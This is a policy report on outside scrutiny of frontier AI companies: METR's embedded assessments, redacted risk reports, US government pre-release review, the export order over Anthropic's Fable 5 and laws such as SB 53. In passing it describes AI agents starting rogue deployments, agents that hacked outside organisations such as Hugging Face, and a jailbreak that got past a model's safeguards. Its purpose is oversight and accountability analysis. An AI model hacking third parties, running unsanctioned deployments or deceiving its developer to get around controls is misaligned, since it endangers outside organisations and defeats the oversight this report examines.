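OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

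Some caution is reasonable when a company first opens its training systems to outsiders, and six people with unlimited access could leak a great deal. But Anthropic handles much the same secrets and had agreed to broader access a month before. The lack of standards is a reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had plausibly kept its commitment under the White House accord, which asks only for external auditors or evaluators, but had not kept Altman's promise. He praised the choice of assessors and hoped that the pilots would lead to fuller access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

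Within three weeks, OpenAI and Apollo were in dispute over the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

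OpenAI's announcement makes Meinke's complaint look serious. For the first stage alone, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour. It also listed internal use among the subjects of the assessment, which access to one part of one model's training would not cover. OpenAI may plan to widen access in stages, in which case the dispute may be about timing. The public knows about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits on its work.

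Google and Meta both gave METR temporary access to internal models in early 2026, but neither is publicly known to host embedded evaluators. SpaceX's AI division is not known to have done either. All three have promised under the White House accord to hire external auditors.

### What METR learned from four companies

METR published its widest review so far, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

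Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. The companies also answered questions about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR combined this information with its own tests and public research. It wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote a public report covering all four. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down.

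Under a new arrangement, the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. But the companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that the companies had removed a number of interesting details without any note to the reader.

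Until it approved the use of its information, any company could also leave without the public finding out. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company started the exercise and quit when the questions became uncomfortable. They also cannot tell whether SpaceX's AI division declined to take part or was never invited.

METR acknowledged that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It said this had affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions during it. METR rarely contested redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

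METR stands by its conclusions, and these admissions do not show that the conclusions are wrong. But because of the omissions, a customer or lawmaker cannot tell from the report which of the four companies monitors its agents worst.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has examined Anthropic more closely than it has any other developer. In its reviews, it has repeatedly accepted the company's conclusion that the risk is low but objected to the evidence for that conclusion.

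In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR (2026) found to be weak evidence because few people had answered it, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

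In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it probably would not have done so on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR noted that Anthropic had shared non-public material for the review, but this later evidence did not depend on the company's private account. The review could correct the record, but it came too late to influence the release because customers had already been using the model for months.

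On 20 October METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low as of July, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

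That conclusion should worry Anthropic more than a plain disagreement would, because its models are quickly becoming more capable. Anthropic had also redacted some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

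The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on this point. The public version acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible, but it hid how close the company thought it was to a threshold in its own safety policy. The public learned this only because METR had read both versions.

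### The assessment of research acceleration

The same work produced METR's most important finding about Anthropic, that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

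METR based its main measurement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. METR compared how fast index scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
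| Range under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier speed. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tailor its models to such tests less than other developers do. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

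Readers can examine those figures, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

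The redactions matter most for predictions. METR had seen forecasts for a future model and detailed figures on training. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that might slow the acceleration. An outside economist who doubted METR's predictions would therefore have trouble testing them.

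Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it, so the redacted pages were not necessarily all alarming.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions also has some merit. If AI research is moving too fast, publishing the methods that sped it up could add to the problem. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding evidence that embarrassed it. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

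Anthropic could redact any non-public information from these November publications, although it had announced in October that it could redact only narrow categories. METR had started the work in August, so an earlier agreement may have governed it. METR's next reports should show whether the narrower right makes a real difference.

Five days after METR's findings, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met. The findings may have contributed to that decision, though the company had already said it was close to the threshold.

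### Bank supervisors and financial auditors

Amodei cited banking as a precedent when he proposed embedded evaluators, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The table compares METR with these examiners and with the accountants who audit listed companies.

| | Bank supervisor | Financial auditor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
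| Source of authority | Law | A contract, but the law requires an audit | An agreement with Anthropic |
| Can the company refuse? | No | It can change auditors but cannot go without one | Yes |
| Who pays? | The regulator | The audited company | METR's donors, with free use of models from Anthropic |
| What can follow a bad finding? | Orders, fines or the removal of managers | The auditor can refuse to approve the accounts | METR can publish it |
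| What does the public learn? | Little, since most findings are confidential | A formal opinion on the accounts | METR's reasoning, with redactions |

The most forceful attack on the comparison came in September, when the writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it is not independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away.

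The charge that METR lacks independence starts from its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Gyges thought these could be worth millions of dollars.

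METR's funding is also a concern. It received $10 million through a programme at RAND, which had received money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspected a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but conceded that this was impossible to prove.

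Some of these ties are more troubling than others. Giving an evaluator free tokens to analyse the company's data is much like giving a bank examiner a desk, and METR mostly used its tokens that way in the November assessment. Free tokens for METR's other research would be closer to a gift. The social ties are harder to dismiss. Accounting rules forbid many such relationships whether or not they affected an audit, because outsiders usually cannot tell if they did.

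METR's published work is the best reply to the charge that it is captured. In May and again in October, it said Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it revealed that the company's private estimates were closer to the threshold than its public wording suggested. A captured evaluator would probably not have volunteered any of this. Most of this work, and the agreement that Anthropic could not veto METR's reports, came after Gyges wrote. However, METR has so far agreed each time that the overall risk was low. It may well have been right, but nobody yet knows how METR would act if it thought Anthropic should stop using a valuable model.

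The criticism of METR's staffing is simpler and largely correct. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. The November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or little more than half a year's work for one person. The team at a very large bank can number in the dozens. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but they cannot watch everything Anthropic does. SecureBio and Accenture will add some capacity, but METR now also has OpenAI's training run to examine.

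The lack of legal power is arguably the most important of the three objections, because more staff and stricter conflict rules would not fix it. Gyges considered it the least important. Bank examiners can demand records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. Contrary to what Gyges suggested, they do not send bankers to prison themselves, but they can refer a case to prosecutors. METR can ask Anthropic for a document and, if Anthropic refuses, tell the public.

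Legal power does not guarantee that problems get fixed either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had found serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Supervisors' findings are confidential, so the public had known little about these problems. METR's readers learn much more about Anthropic than depositors learned about Silicon Valley Bank.

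METR and Transluce have claimed less for this work than Amodei's comparison with banking would suggest. METR wrote that its four-company exercise was "not designed to provide robust accountability", and never described it as equivalent to regulation. Transluce said that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of oversight.

A disclosure rule from financial auditing would help even without an AI regulator. When a listed American company dismisses its auditor, it must disclose this within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the auditor over the accounts. By contrast, the companies in METR's first joint exercise could leave without telling anyone.

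## Government review before release

METR and other private evaluators can examine a model only if its developer agrees. Government testers in the United States and Britain formally need the developer's agreement too. They depend on pre-release access, in which a developer gives a government body a model to test before the public or customers can use it. But a government can also pressure a company in other ways. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

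### The American and British testing institutes

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on research into measuring and reducing risks. Other developers joined this voluntary testing in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

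Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, does similar work and also relies on developers' consent. Staff at both institutes measure how well a model can do dangerous things, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and try to get past its safeguards. They share their findings with the developer, which can fix problems before release. Neither can order a company to delay a model's release.

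The two institutes published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024. But the agreements don't guarantee that the public will see every test result, and often people learn only what the developer chooses to say. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release. It says none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. This is useful evidence, but readers cannot tell how many of those hours the governments contributed or what they concluded.

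### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump returned to office promising to keep the government out of the AI industry's way. In January 2025 he revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share their safety test results. The administration's approach began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that the government approve AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Trump was due to sign a milder order on 21 May but called off the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology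 leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), he was concerned that the order could weaken America's technological edge.

Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, but the final order gives it up to 30. The law firm A&O Shearman called this the most significant change, and a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. CSIS points out that the rejected draft was also voluntary, so industry's objections shortened the review but did not make it voluntary.

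The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the review. It works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests, or benchmarks, of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
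2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is partly to let organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks, strengthen their defences early.

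The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although PBS and many other outlets described them as a period before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, and the order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model first. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had exclusive access for two weeks, the public would get the model after about six weeks.

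The review covers only hacking ability, not biological weapons, misalignment or the other dangers in companies' safety frameworks. It also takes place shortly before release, although the attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order does not require it to publish them.

Vinh Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought defining a covered model would be the hardest part. A model's score depends partly on how many attempts testers allow and which tools they provide.

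The order states that nothing in its section on model review authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". One analysis in Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the president could not have created such a requirement by order without a law giving him the power, and the order cites none. A second Just Security analysis described the classified benchmark as groundwork for a compulsory system and called it regrettable that the administration would not make the review binding. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt officials had abused the process could not sue under the order alone.

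PPC Land, a trade news site, wrote that Trump's review closely mirrors the Biden requirement he had abolished, but the two differ in what companies hand over. Biden's order required them to share the results of their own tests, whereas Trump's invites them to provide the model itself. Although voluntary, Trump's review could give officials considerably more influence over a release, because they can form their own view of a model and then ask the company to wait.

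### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, an official confirmed that it was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

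On 4 August officials met more than ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that only the companies at the meeting learned the details. It was unclear whether the text was final, because those present were still discussing whether to meet again. The White House had the national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce share the work, with no single official in charge.

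Press reports revealed some of the White House plan's contents. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that developers do not have to submit open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, added that the review applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. The review was therefore likely to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but might not affect Meta or SpaceX. People familiar with the talks warned that companies and the White House could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

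The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. Anthropic could switch off a closed model within hours of an order, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can strip out its safeguards. The best argument for the exemption is that the most capable American models are closed, and that delaying weaker open ones would mainly help their Chinese competitors. That argument would no longer hold once an American company released an open model near the frontier.

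The table compares the three kinds of government review.

| | CAISI's agreements | Britain's AI Security Institute | The framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the model | CAISI | The institute | Federal agencies; the NSA's director decides which models qualify |
| How long before release | No standard period | No standard period | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |
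| What testers look for | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and harmful behaviour | Advanced hacking ability |
| Who sees the results | The government and the developer, and sometimes the public | The institute and the developer, and sometimes the public | The government, and developers "as appropriate" |
| Formal power to delay release | None | None | None |

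Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it used to assess models. On 1 September the non-profit group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act. The group wants to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what law supports it, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

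### The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

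The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely source. Under this law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Under a related rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which would explain why the letter covered Anthropic's own staff.

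*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the legal argument plausible but uncertain. A model's weights are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer in Paris asks Fable a question. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

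The government acted because of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Presenting the government's case, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused and so "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

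Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a minor jailbreak. It said that no developer could currently prevent all jailbreaks, and that withdrawing every model that had a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

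The two sides mainly disagreed about whether the jailbreak gave attackers help they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models found the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code. If so, the reported jailbreak was a poor reason for an emergency order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CAISI should be able to repeat the comparison easily, and the government has not published one that contradicts it.

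Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected more harmless programming requests. It reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later the Commerce Department lifted all the controls. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this followed an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

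When it announced the return, Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to any future model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that they can attack both before a broad release. It also promised to have its staff work with the testers, supply computing power for their tests and research, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Like the companies' other voluntary commitments, these carry no penalty for breaking them. But Anthropic has a stronger reason than usual to keep them, because it made them just after the government had shown that it could take a product away.

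The government helped test Fable's safeguards by attacking them before the launch, but it ordered the model withdrawn three days after release. A company that cooperates with testers therefore cannot be sure that officials will accept the result.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned launch, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but not that officials would approve individual customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

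On 24 June Altman spoke to Lutnick about the model. The next day he told staff that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios wrote that the government had approved each company's participation. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

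OpenAI said it agreed to the restriction because this seemed the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. It also objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer systems. The company judged that the most powerful version was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and that it had not reached the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

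CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, 13 days after the limited release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed that account, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies". The official also said that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

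### Whether this amounts to licensing

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, was one of the first to argue that it was creating an involuntary approval system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the center's Adam Conner argued that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He wrote that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps amount to one. In his view, the companies' consent counts for little because the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every developer that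 refuses. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare on 13 October, Conner (2026) again called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, meaning one that exists in practice though not in law. He noted that the administration had still not published the framework, so the public did not know which models it covers or who may read it.

The table compares an ordinary licensing system with the events of June and July.

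| | An ordinary licence | June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company ask first? | Yes, by law | No, but OpenAI limited its release at the government's request |
| What must the product achieve? | Usually a published standard | No published standard |
| Who decides? | A named agency | Several departments and White House offices |
| What happens if the company goes ahead anyway? | A penalty set by law | Possibly an export order, as with Anthropic |
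| Can the company appeal? | Usually, to a tribunal or court | The June order gives it no right to |

Some evidence supports the administration's position. OpenAI was already working with officials on its release before the order against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation. Both cases also happened before the framework was finished, when officials were improvising. The June order states that the review itself creates no licence.

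But the argument that companies are free to refuse is weak. Industry executives told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the arrangement "soft compliance" that a company could not really refuse once the White House considered its model a security risk. "Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. It is unclear whether the term also describes how the framework has worked since August, and the administration could settle that by publishing the framework.

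The other developers have responded mainly according to how much the review would burden them. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had joined a coalition in favour of open-weight models, and the exemption gives them most of what they wanted. Google, whose closed models are likely to qualify for review, has proposed that an independent body with federal oversight check voluntary audits.

### Secrecy, expertise and delay

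Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worried officials most. But keeping the threshold secret means many of a developer's own engineers may not know whether their model will need a review. Tech Policy Press suggested a compromise in which the tests stay classified but developers can use a public measure of computing power or ability to determine whether to expect a review. This would reveal little that helps attackers. The administration could also publish the procedure, the list of participating companies and the number of days each review took without revealing the tests.

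The government's main advantage as a tester is that the NSA knows better than any developer what foreign hackers can already do, so it can better judge how much a model would add to their abilities. Government testers still need help from the companies, as they did when OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that the review might be too short to find some risks and that storing details of many companies' models in federal systems could attract hackers. Private evaluators such as METR look at training and internal use, which the framework apparently leaves out, but they lack the NSA's intelligence about attackers, so neither kind of review can replace the other.

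The delays so far have been short, as the two disputes kept the public from using Fable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 for 13. Delays of that length are reasonable if they let banks and hospitals repair serious flaws before criminals get the same tool, but wasteful if officials only confirm what the developer's tests already showed. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell which happened. Repeated delays might also push customers towards foreign models that no American official reviews. An article in Lawfare noted that Chinese open-weight models had grown from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

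Foreign governments face a different kind of delay. Read literally, the June letter would have stopped Britain's testers from using Fable and Mythos, although Anthropic had relied on their work before the launch. Conner also asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, American secrecy would weaken one of the few public bodies outside the US that can check these systems.

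### The risk of political use

A government that can hold back a company's most valuable product can ask for favours in return for allowing its release. The James Madison Institute warned that officials could begin with sensible safety conditions and end by controlling what models may say. Conner imagined an administration giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the opposition, or delaying one company's model to help a competitor. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but nothing in the June order would reveal them if they happened.

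Anthropic's treatment made these fears more concrete. In February the Pentagon had moved to label the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over its military contract, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court when the export letter arrived. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the letter as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

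But two weeks later, it restricted OpenAI's. As Axios observed at the time, this weakens the claim that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. The treatment was still unequal, because OpenAI received a request before launch and Anthropic received a legal order after it. Sacks attributes the difference to Anthropic having already refused a request. Outsiders could check this claim if officials published the letter and their earlier messages to the company.

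## How law can make a published safety policy binding

The export letter to Anthropic had legal force, but neither the letter nor the federal framework for reviewing models gave the public a rule to read. Lawmakers and courts can bind companies more openly. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to write a safety framework and follow it. Under consumer protection laws that long predate today's AI, regulators and courts can also treat a broken safety promise as deceptive or unfair.

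### Laws that require a framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), it was likely to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal deployment. With each new model above the computing threshold, the company must also publish a report summarising the risk assessments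 under its framework. Companies with less revenue must publish a shorter report but don't need a framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced much of its text with language from California's law. Under the amendments, a first violation can cost a company at most $1 million and each later one $3 million, a tenth of the original maximums, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It also gave the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write and enforce rules (Davis Wright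 Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

The European Union's AI Act has applied to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU since 2 August 2025. It places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These companies can comply by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A company that does so gives the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, and publishes summaries of these only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

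| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Companies with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they must publish | The framework, and a report on each new covered model | Their safety protocols | Summaries, where needed to manage risk |
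| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
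| Enforcement by early December 2026 | No penalty publicly known | None yet | Requests for information |

Signing the European code is voluntary. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories to the full code. xAI signed only the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Nvidia is not on the Commission's list.

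Meta must still meet all its duties under the AI Act, but it gave up a convenient way of proving compliance. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the agents that hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents. One difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models on the European market, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

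### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

The reporting rule in California's SB 53 has had one serious test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but California Assembly staff summarised that as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

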